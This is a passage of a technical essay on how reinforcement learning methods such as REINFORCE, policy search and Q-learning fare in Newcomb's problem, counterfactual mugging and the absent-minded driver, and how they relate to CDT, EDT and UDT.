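A search over whole policies needs very little to solve the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the payoffs are again 10 and 5 and the predictor is reliable. The agent sees whether the box the predictor controls is full or empty. In each case it can take that box alone or both boxes, so it has four deterministic policies.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | What the agent finds | Return |
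|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | A full box | 10 |
| Take one | Take both | A full box | 10 |
| Take both | Take both | An empty box | 5 |
| Take both | Take one | An empty box | 0 |

A learner that runs each policy once and records the result discovers that it should leave the smaller sum behind when it sees a full box. It doesn't need a theory of the predictor to do this. It also never compares the two actions on the assumption that the box is full, which is the comparison that leads followers of CDT and EDT to take both sums.

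An early version of this argument appears in an online exchange. In *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, IAFF-User-111 (2015) proposed linking the two through a model that gives the probability of each trajectory (the full sequence of events in an episode) under each policy. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at first objected that a policy in this setting affects the world only through the agent's actions. He reasoned that CDT, EDT and UDT therefore agree, because what the agent would do after observing X matters only once it has observed X.

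Christiano suggested forgetting as a possible exception. If an agent keeps no record of its past states, its choice of policy affects both what it should believe about its current state and what happens next. As far as he could tell, direct policy search was the only algorithm people used for such problems. He wrote that this is the same as UDT, not CDT, if the episodes are independent.

A small example shows what he had in mind. In each episode an agent passes through two identical rooms and presses one of two buttons in each. It earns 1 if it presses different buttons, but it can't remember whether it has already been in the other room. If it presses the left button with probability c, its expected reward is J = 2c(1 − c). This is highest at c = ½, while an agent that always presses the same button earns nothing. A search over values of c finds the best policy. REINFORCE finds it too, because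 it records both presses and its average gradient, 2 − 4c, equals the slope of J.

IAFF-User-111 replied that the model could also contain correlations between the policy and the world that do not run through the agent's actions. Christiano conceded that the proposal could then distinguish UDT and EDT from CDT. But his earlier remark that direct policy search is the same as UDT was about forgetting, where the policy has effects only through the agent's actions. With a predictor, the policy also affects the return through the prediction, and search methods differ in whether they detect this effect.

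### Learners that value what they choose

Evolution can act as a whole-policy search, since it selects among individuals by their total payoff. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players from a population of predictors with players from a population of agents whose choices they predict. One type of agent takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities and one-boxes, while the other type ignores it and two-boxes. Predictors can observe an agent's type, and Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the one-boxers. They add a causal analysis to prove that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

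With the payoffs used here, one-boxers would earn 10 and two-boxers 5. If each type reproduced in proportion to its payoff, one-boxers would grow from 1% of the population to more than half in seven generations. This result depends on whether the predictors can tell the types apart. If they knew only the share of one-boxers in the population and filled boxes at that rate, two-boxers would earn 5 more than one-boxers in every generation and take over.

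Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, reaches a similar result for an individual learner. His learner follows the law of effect, meaning it repeats choices that were followed by high rewards in past problems of a similar structure. He shows that this leads to EDT and describes the proof as trivial. The average reward that followed a choice estimates the expected reward given that choice, which EDT uses to rank acts. The learner doesn't need to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

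In the original Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing useful before it chooses, so EDT and UDT agree. In the transparent version, what an agent learns by the law of effect depends on which past problems it counts as similar. Suppose the predictor sometimes errs, so that the agent has tried both actions after seeing a full box, and received 10 for taking one box and 15 for taking both. If it groups its experience by what it saw, it will take both, as EDT recommends. If it instead records which complete policy it was following, and averages the return over all episodes under that policy, it will find that one-boxing on a full box does better, as UDT recommends.

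The policy that a search finds also depends on where the reward comes from. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents whose reward comes from an overseer who calculates the expected utility of the chosen action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and he shows when each theory describes the agent's behaviour. Suppose the overseer follows CDT and assigns the opaque box a fixed probability m of being full. The reward is then 10m for one-boxing and 10m + 5 for two-boxing. A search over whole policies that uses this reward will find two-boxing, although J measured in real money is highest for one-boxing. Meyer and colleagues also concluded from their experiments that how the agent receives rewards, and for what, was crucial to its decisions.

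### Why REINFORCE moves towards two-boxing

REINFORCE moves in the wrong direction in Newcomb's problem, even though it resembles a whole-policy method because it uses the return from complete episodes and never estimates an action value.

The reason lies in the slope of the ex ante value, J = p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p), where p is again the probability of one-boxing. By the product rule, this slope is

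[10p − (5 + 10p)] + [p · 10 + (1 − p) · 10] = −5 + 10 = +5.

The first bracket is the effect of taking one action more often and the other less often, with the rewards held at their current values. The second is the effect of the policy on the rewards. In an MDP the rewards do not depend on the policy, so the second bracket is zero and the derivation of REINFORCE leaves it out. REINFORCE therefore estimates only the first bracket, which is −5 at every value of p.

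For example, a learner with p = ½ has four equally likely outcomes: it one-boxes and gets 10 or 0, or it two-boxes and gets 15 or 5. The gradient of log π with respect to p is 2 for one-boxing and −2 for two-boxing. Multiplying each return by its gradient gives 20, 0, −30 and −10, which average −5. More episodes give a more precise estimate of this average but do not change its sign. Designers often subtract a baseline, such as the average return so far, from each return to reduce noise, but this also leaves the average product at −5.

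The movement away from one-boxing can be slow enough to miss. A program usually adjusts a parameter θ with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps p between 0 and 1. The average gradient with respect to θ is then −5p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the agent nearly always one-boxes. At a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring noise, p takes about 270 episodes to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, but about 2,160 to fall from 0.99 to 0.5. A short experiment that starts near one-boxing could therefore make it look as if REINFORCE had learned to one-box.

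### Perturbing the whole policy

Black-box search avoids the error by changing the policy slightly, running each version and comparing average returns. The average return is 7 when p is 0.4 and 8 when p is 0.6, so the estimated slope is 1/0.2 = 5. This is correct because each average includes the predictor's response to the policy the learner was running. A search that follows this slope moves towards one-boxing.

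The learner needs a lot of data to do this because individual returns vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 at these values of p. It needs about 240 episodes at each setting before the difference of 1 is twice its standard error. If it compares 0.49 with 0.51, the expected difference is only 0.1 and it needs about 25,000 episodes at each setting. Larger perturbations require fewer episodes but give a cruder estimate of the slope when J is curved.

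The comparison also fails if the predictor reacts too slowly, which is one reason Christiano's condition of independent episodes matters. Suppose the predictor fills the box according to how often the agent one-boxed over the last several thousand episodes. The learner has long one-boxed with probability p and now briefly tries a different probability, p′. The box is still full with probability p, so the trial earns 5 + 10p − 5p′ on average. This falls as p′ rises, so the search moves towards two-boxing. To measure J, the learner would have to run each candidate policy until the predictor had caught up and discard the episodes before that.

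Delays of this kind probably also occur outside thought experiments. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose lending policy gradually changes its applicants' credit scores. In each period, the average score moves a fraction β of the way towards a level that depends on the bank's approval rate. If β is ½ and the approval rate stays constant after a change of policy, about 97% of the shift has happened after five periods. A bank that evaluated the new policy after one period would mostly measure its performance on the old population.

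### When the predictor can see the random draw

Plain REINFORCE does learn to one-box in one version of Newcomb's problem. A program usually generates its random choices from a seed, a starting number that fixes all the later draws. A predictor that has both the source code and the seed can work out which action the agent will take, not just its probability. It fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing always earns 10 and two-boxing 5.

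The ex ante value is p · 10 + (1 − p) · 5 = 5 + 5p. The rewards no longer depend on p, so the second bracket is zero and the score-function gradient is 10 − 5 = +5. REINFORCE therefore moves p in opposite directions under the two predictors, even though every policy has the same value under both.

Intermediate cases follow the same pattern. Suppose the predictor sees the draw in a fraction k of episodes and otherwise makes an independent draw from the policy.

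| Fraction of episodes in which the predictor sees the draw, k | Score-function gradient, 10k − 5 | True slope of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +5 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.75 | +2.5 | +5 |
| 1 | +5 | +5 |

When the predictor can see the seed, policy gradients are sound in the original Newcomb's problem, but so are value-based learners, since a predictor that knows the action turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. Policy gradients may not be sound in other problems where the predictor can see the seed.

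The transparent version shows that seeing the seed is not enough. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box, and suppose it always takes both boxes on seeing an empty one. The predictor shows a full box only when the seed would make the agent one-box. In those episodes the agent records one-boxing and a return of 10. When the seed would make the agent two-box on a full box, the agent sees an empty box, so it never records the choice that caused the box to be empty. Plain REINFORCE then has an average gradient of +10 with respect to p, which has the right sign but is twice the true slope of +5.

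But many policy-gradient programs use the estimated value of the current state as the baseline. The value of seeing a full box is 10, because the agent always one-boxes there, so the return minus the baseline is zero and the learner gets no signal to change p. If it starts at p = 0.3, it stays there and earns an average of 6.5 per episode, although it could earn 10. Policy gradients are sound if the predictor responds only to choices that the agent makes and records in the same episode. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition too, since the payment after heads depends on an answer the agent gives only after tails.

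### Correcting the gradient

Much of the work on performative RL uses gradient steps that ignore the policy's effect on the environment. Mandal and colleagues analysed a learner that takes one step after each deployment, treating the current rewards as fixed, instead of retraining fully. They proved that it converges to a stable policy if the steps are small enough and the penalty is suitable. In Newcomb's problem the current rewards always favour two-boxing by 5, so without the penalty this learner moves the same way as REINFORCE.

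*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) extends the analysis to several agents that learn at once. In the games it studies, a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own policy. The paper shows that two standard policy-gradient methods come close to a performatively stable equilibrium, though the guarantee covers the best point reached during training, not necessarily the last. Policy-gradient methods therefore also have results showing convergence to stability, a property that two-boxing has and one-boxing lacks.

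Basu and colleagues instead derive the gradient of J when rewards and transitions both depend on the policy. This adds two terms to the usual gradient. The first is the gradient of the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. In Newcomb's problem it averages +10, exactly the amount REINFORCE leaves out.

The second added term is for environments in which the policy affects what the agent observes. It uses the gradient of the log-probability of each transition. The transparent version requires this term if the predictor samples independently from the policy. At p = ½ the usual gradient is −2.5, because two-boxing earns 5 more in the half of episodes with a full box. A full box is worth 12.5 on average and an empty one 5, so the effect of p on which box the agent sees adds 7.5, which gives the true gradient of +5.

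The printed theorem multiplies this term by the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the state in which the agent takes it. The advantage does not depend on which state comes next, so the product averages to zero and the 7.5 disappears. The algorithm instead multiplies the term by the return the agent received from that step onwards, minus an estimate of the state's value. That return depends on the next state, so the algorithm recovers the 7.5.

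A learner cannot calculate either correction from its ordinary episodes alone, because it also needs a differentiable model of how the environment responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, it would have to know or estimate that the box is full with probability p. Someone who knows this can solve the problem without RL, so the method is most useful where the general form of the response is known but the best policy is hard to calculate.

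The convergence guarantee is also weak. Basu and colleagues' theorem leaves an error that more training does not remove, although they describe their algorithm as converging to performatively optimal policies if the environment responds smoothly. This error grows with the environment's sensitivity to the policy and with how poorly the learner's behaviour covers what the optimal policy does. With the Newcomb payoffs, their bound allows an error of at least 40, while the worst policy is only 5 below the best. For a narrower class of environments, they reduce the error to half the range of possible returns. They suggest that some bias may be inherent in performative RL and note that it vanishes if the environment stops responding to the policy over time.

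The algorithm can do much better than its bound. In Newcomb's problem the corrected gradient is +5 everywhere, so following it leads to one-boxing. Basu and colleagues also compared the algorithm with two methods designed to find stable policies, using a gridworld, a small simulation in which an agent moves between squares. After 1,000 iterations, averaged over 20 runs, their algorithm earned about 18, a version with a bonus for randomness earned about 11, and the other two methods did not improve notably from a starting value near 0. Their algorithm's policy was still changing at the end. *Performative Policy Gradient*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the gridworld as the only benchmark then available for performative RL, so the evidence comes from a single kind of environment.

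### Estimating the response from deployments

Chen and Huang avoid the need for a model by using black-box search. Each iteration of their algorithm has four steps.

1. The learner picks a random small change to the policy that raises the probabilities of some actions and lowers others in the same state by the same total.
2. It deploys the policy with this change added and then with it subtracted. It estimates the return of each version in the environment that this version creates.
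3. It multiplies the change by the difference between the two returns and averages the result over many random changes. After scaling, this estimates the slope of J in every direction.
4. In each state, it finds the action with the steepest estimated slope and moves the policy part of the way towards taking that action almost always.

The learner also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, so that adding or subtracting a change always gives a valid policy.

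Chen and Huang prove that the number of policy evaluations grows roughly as ε⁻⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be four times as accurate, which takes about 16 times as many episodes if the learner evaluates policies by averaging episodes. Such a learner would need about 256 times as many episodes in total. These are upper bounds, and an easy problem may need far less data.

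Their guarantee requires that the response is smooth, the bonus for randomness is strong enough, and the agent visits every state often enough. With a bonus large enough to satisfy their condition, the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem would one-box only about 52% of the time. The penalty in the retraining theorem of Mandal and colleagues gives a similar figure, 49%, even though that theorem's method seeks a stable policy rather than the optimal one.

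But Newcomb's problem does not need such a large bonus. J is a straight line in p, so with any positive bonus the objective has a single peak. The algorithm will find this peak, because the theorem that it reaches a point where no small change helps does not require the strong condition. With the original payoffs and a bonus weight of 1, the peak is at p = 0.993. In Chen and Huang's own simulation, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the score included the bonus.

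The smoothness assumption matters more. Suppose a strict predictor fills the box only if the agent one-boxes with probability at least 0.99. Below that threshold the box is always empty and J is 5(1 − p), so every small increase in p lowers the return. At the threshold J jumps to 10.05. A learner that starts at p = ½ and tests only small changes will move to two-boxing and earn 5. It correctly evaluates each policy it tries, but it misses the best one because it never tries a policy with p of at least 0.99. UDT would compare all the policies, but that is practical for a learner only in very small problems.

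### Predicting return from the policy

A learner could also reuse what it learns about one policy to evaluate others. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, train a neural network that takes a policy as input and predicts its expected return. They then hold this network fixed and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the predicted return. This adjustment needs no new episodes, although they recommend occasionally checking that real performance is still improving.

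For Newcomb's problem, the network would only need to learn a straight line. A policy with p = 0.2 earns 6 on average and one with p = 0.8 earns 9, so the line through these points has a slope of 5. The returns already include the effect of the predictor's response, so the learner doesn't need a separate correction or a model of the predictor.

Real policies are harder to use as an input, since a policy may be a neural network with many parameters. Harb and colleagues solve this with what they call a fingerprint. They feed the policy a small set of artificial states and give the resulting action probabilities to the evaluation network. Training adjusts the artificial states so that these probabilities become more informative about the return. A fingerprint can include how the policy would act in a state that the agent did not visit in a given episode, which might help in counterfactual mugging.

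Their experiments gave good results but used a great deal of data. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they ran 1,000 random policies for 100 episodes each. They discarded every policy that averaged more than 30 of a possible 100 points and trained the network on the rest. Adjusting simple linear policies through the trained network raised their scores to about 70. For policies with a hidden layer, giving the network the raw parameters failed, but giving it a fingerprint from 20 artificial states led to nearly optimal policies.

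The Swimmer experiment, in which a simulated worm has to move forward, used 2,000 policies with 500 episodes each, or a million episodes in total. All five policies that were then improved beat the published scores of three leading RL algorithms. This is partly because those algorithms discount future rewards, which is particularly harmful in Swimmer, while the network predicts the undiscounted total.

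In his last comment in the 2015 exchange, Christiano pointed out that an agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour can make its models disagree. If it trains one model to predict the expected return of a policy and another to predict the probability of each trajectory, the average return implied by the second need not match the prediction of the first. This matters for choosing a method, because a policy evaluation network needs only the first model, while the corrected gradient of Basu and colleagues depends on probabilities for individual transitions. Errors in those probabilities affect the direction in which the gradient moves the policy.

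Harb and colleagues tested the network only in ordinary MDPs, where the policy affects the return only through the agent's actions. A predictor could make the relation between policy and return much less regular. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only one in a hundred policies would earn the larger sum from the strict predictor, which requires 99% one-boxing. A network trained on a few dozen such policies would probably see none that earned the larger sum, and so would learn that one-boxing lowers the return.

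## Treating the predictor's simulation as part of the episode

A predictor that works by running the agent's program makes the agent choose twice, once inside the prediction and once for real. If the agent cannot tell the two choices apart, it faces much the same problem as the forgetful agent in the two identical rooms. REINFORCE solves that problem by recording both choices, so if a learner could also record what its simulated copy did, ordinary RL might not need a separate correction for the predictor's response.

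The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor built a general model of such problems in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent sees an observation at each step, chooses an action, and remembers nothing of earlier steps. Different states can produce the same observation. The episode ends in a terminal state with a utility, after a finite expected number of steps. The model is "Cartesian" because it draws a sharp line between the agent and everything else. To fit a predictor into it, the modeller must identify the part of the predictor that runs the agent and treat it as another place where the agent acts.

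### Newcomb's problem in two steps

With the payoffs of 10 and 5, the episode for Newcomb's problem runs as follows.

1. The predictor runs the agent. If this copy one-boxes, the predictor fills the opaque box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty.
2. The agent chooses for real and collects what it finds.

One-boxing in the first step adds 10 to the final return, whatever the agent does later, while one-boxing in the second step still lowers it by 5. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be in either step therefore expects to gain ½ · 10 − ½ · 5 = 2.5 by one-boxing. This calculation counts only what the choice causes in each step, so even a CDT agent would one-box.

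The same change fixes REINFORCE. If the agent again one-boxes with probability p = ½, the gradients of log π are 2 and −2, and the four combinations of choices are equally likely.

| Simulated choice | Real choice | Return | Return × gradient, simulated step | Return × gradient, real step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | +20 | +20 |
| One-box | Two-box | 15 | +30 | −30 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
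| Two-box | Two-box | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Average | | 7.5 | +10 | −5 |

A learner that records only its real choices estimates the slope of J as −5, as shown in the last column. Recording the simulated step as well adds +10, which gives the true slope, +5.

Someone has to give the learner that record of what its copy chose and which real return followed, and few predictors would have any reason to report this. The copy's random draws must also be independent of the agent's. If the predictor uses the agent's own seed, both steps always contain the same choice, and the recorded gradient is +10, which has the right sign but is twice the correct size.

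### Taylor's theorem

Equal credence in the two steps seemed natural because every episode contains each step once. In other problems, the agent may be in some states more often than others, and these frequencies can depend on its policy. For such cases, the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the agent's credence that it is in a given state proportional to the expected number of times it would be in that state with its present observation.

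Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in an episode under policy π, and let q(a | s) be the action value of a in s. The score of action a on observation o is

Σ N(s) · q(a | s), summed over the states s that produce o.

Dividing the weights by the total number of visits would turn them into probabilities without changing which action scores highest. Taylor's local optimality condition requires every action that π takes with positive probability on seeing o to have the highest score. The condition resembles strong ratifiability, except that it averages over all the places the agent might be, including simulations. An agent that uses CDT with SIA credences and expects to follow a policy that meets the condition has no reason to depart from it.

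Taylor proves that every updateless policy meets this condition.

1. Suppose π sometimes takes b on seeing o, although a has a higher score. Let π′ be the same policy with a small probability ε moved from b to a.
2. Compare the two policies one visit at a time. Whenever π′ meets o in state s, its choice there improves the expected return by ε · [q(a | s) − q(b | s)].
3. The total gain in J is the sum of these improvements over all visits that π′ makes.
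4. When ε is small, π′ visits each state almost as often as π does. The gain is therefore close to ε times the difference between the two scores, which is positive. So π did not maximise J.

The proof also shows that the difference in scores is the slope of J. In Newcomb's problem that slope is +5 for every p, so one-boxing is the only policy that passes.

Counterfactual mugging works in the same way if, after heads, the predictor runs the agent as though the coin had landed tails. An agent that hears the request for money is then equally likely to be the real agent, for whom paying costs 1, or the copy, for whom paying brings in 10. Each case occurs in half of all episodes, so paying earns an average of ½ · 10 − ½ · 1 = 4.5 more than refusing, which is again the slope of J.

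In the transparent version, the predictor shows its copy of the agent a full box, so an agent that sees a full box may be the copy and can no longer conclude that the real box is full. If the agent takes one box with probability p when it sees a full box, and always takes both when it sees an empty one, then on seeing a full box, taking one scores 10 − 10p more than taking both. Taking one box is therefore better when p is below 1, and the two actions tie when p is 1.

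### The absent-minded driver

The theorem has an older relative. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a similar result in 1997, in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. A driver on the way home will pass two identical exits and cannot remember, on reaching one, whether it is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability c each time, the ex ante value is

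J = 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability c. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c and leaving is worth 0. At the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. The difference in scores between continuing and leaving, weighted by the probability of reaching each exit, is (4 − 3c) + c · (1 − 4) = 4 − 6c, which is zero at c = 2/3. At that value the driver's SIA credences are 3/5 for the first exit and 2/5 for the second, and continuing and leaving are each worth 1.6. The local condition and the ex ante calculation give the same policy.

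A policy can pass the test without being optimal. Wei Dai proposed payoffs of 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit then earns J = 1 − c + 2c² on average, which is highest when the driver always continues and earns 2. Always leaving earns only 1 but also passes the test. A driver who expects to leave at every exit is sure that this is the first one. Continuing just this once would mean leaving at the second exit and earning 0 instead of 1, so the driver leaves.

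The driver treats its choice at the other exit as fixed, although the same policy makes both choices. Dai thinks this reasoning is absurd, and that calling CDT with SIA a form of UDT understates this. Taylor had compared the gap between CDT with SIA and UDT to the gap between a Nash equilibrium and the best outcome in a cooperative game.

A learner can fall into the same trap. The slope of J is 4c − 1, so gradient ascent that starts with c below ¼ ends at c = 0 with a value of 1. REINFORCE does the same, even though it records both exits and its gradient is correct. If c started at a uniformly random value, a quarter of runs would fail this way. Comparing the returns at c = 0 and c = 1 would avoid the trap, but few real policies have only one parameter.

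### EDT and the self-sampling assumption

EDT does better on Dai's version because it treats one choice as evidence about the other. In a comment under Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld combined EDT with the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, the agent first calculates the probability of each complete history, given that it makes its observation at least once. It then divides each history's probability equally among the occasions in that history on which it makes the observation.

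To evaluate action a on seeing o, the agent supposes that it takes a every time it sees o and follows its existing policy otherwise. A history in which it sees o three times contributes three terms, each weighted by a third of that history's probability, so the weights add up to the history's full probability. The total is the expected utility over all histories that contain o. If the chance of ever seeing o does not depend on how the agent would respond to it, maximising this total is the same as maximising J over the possible responses to o. Every updateless policy therefore passes this test too. In Dai's version of the driver problem, always continuing is worth 2 and always leaving is worth 1, so only always continuing passes.

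Dai asked whether dividing up the probabilities and adding them together again served any purpose. Oesterheld replied that its only purpose was to give EDT the beliefs about its location that people expect it to have, and that he thought the step was nonsense mathematically.

The pairing of decision theory with anthropic assumption matters, however. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent in 60% of episodes and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. One-boxing is then slightly better, since J has a slope of +1. Under SIA the agent's credence that it is in a simulation is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so by CDT one-boxing gains 0.375 · 10 − 0.625 · 5 = 0.625. Under SSA the credence is 0.3, so by CDT one-boxing loses 0.5 and the agent two-boxes.

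Oesterheld's test can still accept a poor policy when the agent makes several different observations. Suppose one copy sees 1 and another sees 2. They earn 2 if both answer *b*, 1 if both answer *a*, and nothing if they differ. The policy of always answering *a* passes the test, because changing the answer to a single observation lowers the return to 0. UDT 1.1 compares all four mappings from observations to answers and finds that always answering *b* is better. An EDT agent might treat similar observations as evidence about each other, but Oesterheld notes that his result then no longer holds, as an example by Vincent Conitzer showed.

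The AI researcher Abram Demski at first summed up these results by equating CDT+SIA, EDT+SSA and UDT 1.0. Dai objected that they differ in how well they coordinate, ranking UDT 1.0 first, EDT+SSA second and CDT+SIA third. CDT+SIA can't coordinate copies even when they see the same thing. EDT+SSA can coordinate those copies, but not copies that see different things. UDT 1.0 can probably coordinate copies that see different things in some cases, but other cases require UDT 1.1. Demski agreed and marked his equation as wrong.

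### Predictors that respond in other ways

Taylor's theorem applies when the policy affects the world only through the agent and exact copies of it. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how much further the idea extends. They describe each part of the environment that responds to the agent's policy with a dependence function F, which gives that part's behaviour for each possible policy. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has F(p) = p.

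A predictor that runs the agent twice and fills the box only if both copies one-box has F(p) = p². The two simulated steps and the real one look alike to the agent. In each simulation, one-boxing is worth 10 more if the other copy also one-boxes, which happens with probability p. In the real step, one-boxing gives up 5. Over the three steps, one-boxing therefore scores 20p − 5 more than two-boxing, which matches the slope of J = 5(1 − p) + 10p². This creates the same kind of trap as Dai's payoffs, because a learner that starts below p = ¼ drifts to two-boxing even if it records every simulated choice perfectly.

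Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of independent simulations can produce a dependence function exactly when the function is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Some simple functions fail this test. For example, a predictor might fill the box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing. This predictor never fills the box at p = 0, so if it worked by running N simulations, it would have to leave the box empty whenever all N two-boxed. At p = ½ this happens with probability (½)ᴺ, so the predictor could not fill the box with certainty, as the formula requires.

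Cooper and colleagues have two ways around this. If F is continuous, a series of simulation models approximates it ever more closely, and the best policies in these models approach the best policies in the real problem. If F is differentiable, the agent needs no simulation model. Its credence that it is a given part of the environment can depend on how often that part acts and how strongly it responds to small changes in the policy. They call this rule Generalised Generalised Thirding, after "thirding", philosophers' name for SIA's answer to a well-known puzzle. A policy is consistent with CDT under this rule exactly when no small shift towards any action has a positive first-order effect on J. All updateless policies meet that condition.

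Some very bad ones do too. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, where p is Dorothea's probability of cooperating. This is the probability she would have if, each time, she ran three copies of Dorothea, followed the majority choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea should then give credence 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six copies.

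Three policies are consistent with CDT under these credences. Dorothea can always defect, which has a value of 2.08. She can cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which has a value of 2.19, the highest of any policy. Or she can cooperate with probability of about 0.36, which has a value of 1.68, the lowest of any policy. This last policy is consistent with CDT because J is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum. Gradient ascent would move away from the minimum if anything disturbed the policy.

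The approach fails for some predictors whose behaviour jumps as the policy changes. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with such a jump in which no reasonable assignment of credences makes CDT accept the optimal policy. They call an assignment reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, believes that it influences what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations its policy rules out. They also show that the results require each part of the environment to randomise independently every time it acts.

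To use the rule for differentiable functions, a learning agent must know how strongly the environment responds to its policy. The corrected policy gradient of Basu and colleagues requires the same information. Exact simulations make this easier because a record of the copies' choices would supply the information, but a predictor that reasons about the agent's code without running it leaves no such record.

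### Learning without memory

RL researchers had encountered most of this mathematics long before, in work on robots that cannot see everything around them. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation that several states may share. A memoryless policy responds to that observation alone, so the problem is almost the same as Taylor's, except that the learner does not know the environment.

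In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan define the value of an observation as the average value of the states that can produce it, weighted by how often the agent is in each state when it sees that observation. These are SIA's weights, in a setting with no simulations or puzzles about identity. The weights depend on the policy, so changing what the agent does on one observation can raise the value of a second and lower the value of a third. Singh and colleagues show that there may be no policy that maximises the value of every observation at once. They recommend judging a policy by its average reward over time instead. By that standard, a loss at one observation is acceptable if it brings a larger gain at another, which is the kind of trade an agent makes when it pays in counterfactual mugging.

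They also worked out what Q-learning converges to in a POMDP if the learner explores with a fixed policy. Their result implies that recording the simulated step is not enough to make Q-learning one-box. After the simulated choice, Q-learning updates its estimate towards the value of the next observation, and that observation is the same whether the box is full or empty. One-boxing in the simulation therefore gets no credit for filling the box. Half of the updates for each action come from the simulated choice and half from the real choice, where two-boxing earns 5 more. The estimates settle at 2.5 + 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing.

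A learner that instead averages the complete return after each choice gets 7.5 + 2.5p for one-boxing and 5 + 2.5p for two-boxing, so it prefers to one-box. Including the simulated step helps only a learner that waits for the real outcome.

Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested an algorithm of this second type, which Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan had proposed. It estimates the total future reward after each action, relative to the average, and slightly raises the probability of actions that do better than the others on the same observation. In one of the four test problems, a five-move extension of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a predictor of sorts. It kept a running record of how often the learner had made each move and played the best reply.

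Williams and Singh put that record into the hidden state, so that the opponent's reaction became an ordinary consequence of the learner's past moves. Always playing the same move would eventually lose every round. The best policy breaks even by playing two of the moves a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 rounds, the learner's probabilities were all within about 0.01 of these values. In another problem, the learner assigned jobs to three servers without seeing their queues. Its randomised policy placed 95% of jobs, compared with 87% for the best deterministic policy. The published results are from single runs, though Williams and Singh report similar results from repeated runs.

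The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, so it could get stuck in Dai's version of the driver problem. Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, avoids this by redefining an action's value. To evaluate action *a* on observation *o*, his learner takes *a* every time it sees *o* throughout an episode, and records the return from the first occurrence of *o* onwards. For Dai's driver, continuing is then worth 2 and leaving is worth 1. Oesterheld's version of EDT makes the same comparison, though Perkins chose it because he wanted a learning rule whose stable points were all worth reaching.

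Perkins proves that a deterministic policy is greedy with respect to these values exactly when no change to its response on a single observation would improve it. If his algorithm converges, it almost surely converges to such a policy, and he conjectures that it always converges. Q-learning and Sarsa have no such guarantee, and he constructs problems in which they cannot converge to any policy.

Perkins's learner would also solve the ordinary Newcomb's problem without a record of the simulation. It tests one-boxing by following that policy for a whole episode, so the predictor simulates one-boxing and fills the box, and the return is 10. The learner could fail in the transparent version, where the agent sees whether the box is full before choosing. When it tests taking both boxes on seeing a full one, the predictor leaves the real box empty, so the learner never sees a full box and has nothing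 to record. Perkins's proof and Oesterheld's argument both assume that the chance of meeting an observation does not depend on how the agent would respond to it. This assumption holds again if the simulation counts as part of the episode, because the simulated copy always sees a full box.

Changing the policy for one observation at a time still leaves local optima. Perkins found them in a small maze where the agent could see only whether the squares to its left and right were open. He ran the learner 100 times with each type of policy.

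- With no memory, there were 256 possible policies, and every run reached the same one, worth 0.24.
- With memory of one previous observation, 75 runs reached a policy worth 0.62 and 25 stopped at one worth 0.30.
- With a two-state internal memory, the runs that settled did so on 11 different policies, worth between 0.12 and 0.62.

No general method is likely to remove this problem without a lot of computation. Finding the best memoryless policy in a POMDP is NP-hard even when the agent knows the environment completely, so the time needed to find it probably grows very quickly with the size of the POMDP. Taylor hoped her local condition would make UDT easier to compute in some cases, and it does, but only for an agent that can accept a local optimum.

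### Standard agents in environments that simulate them

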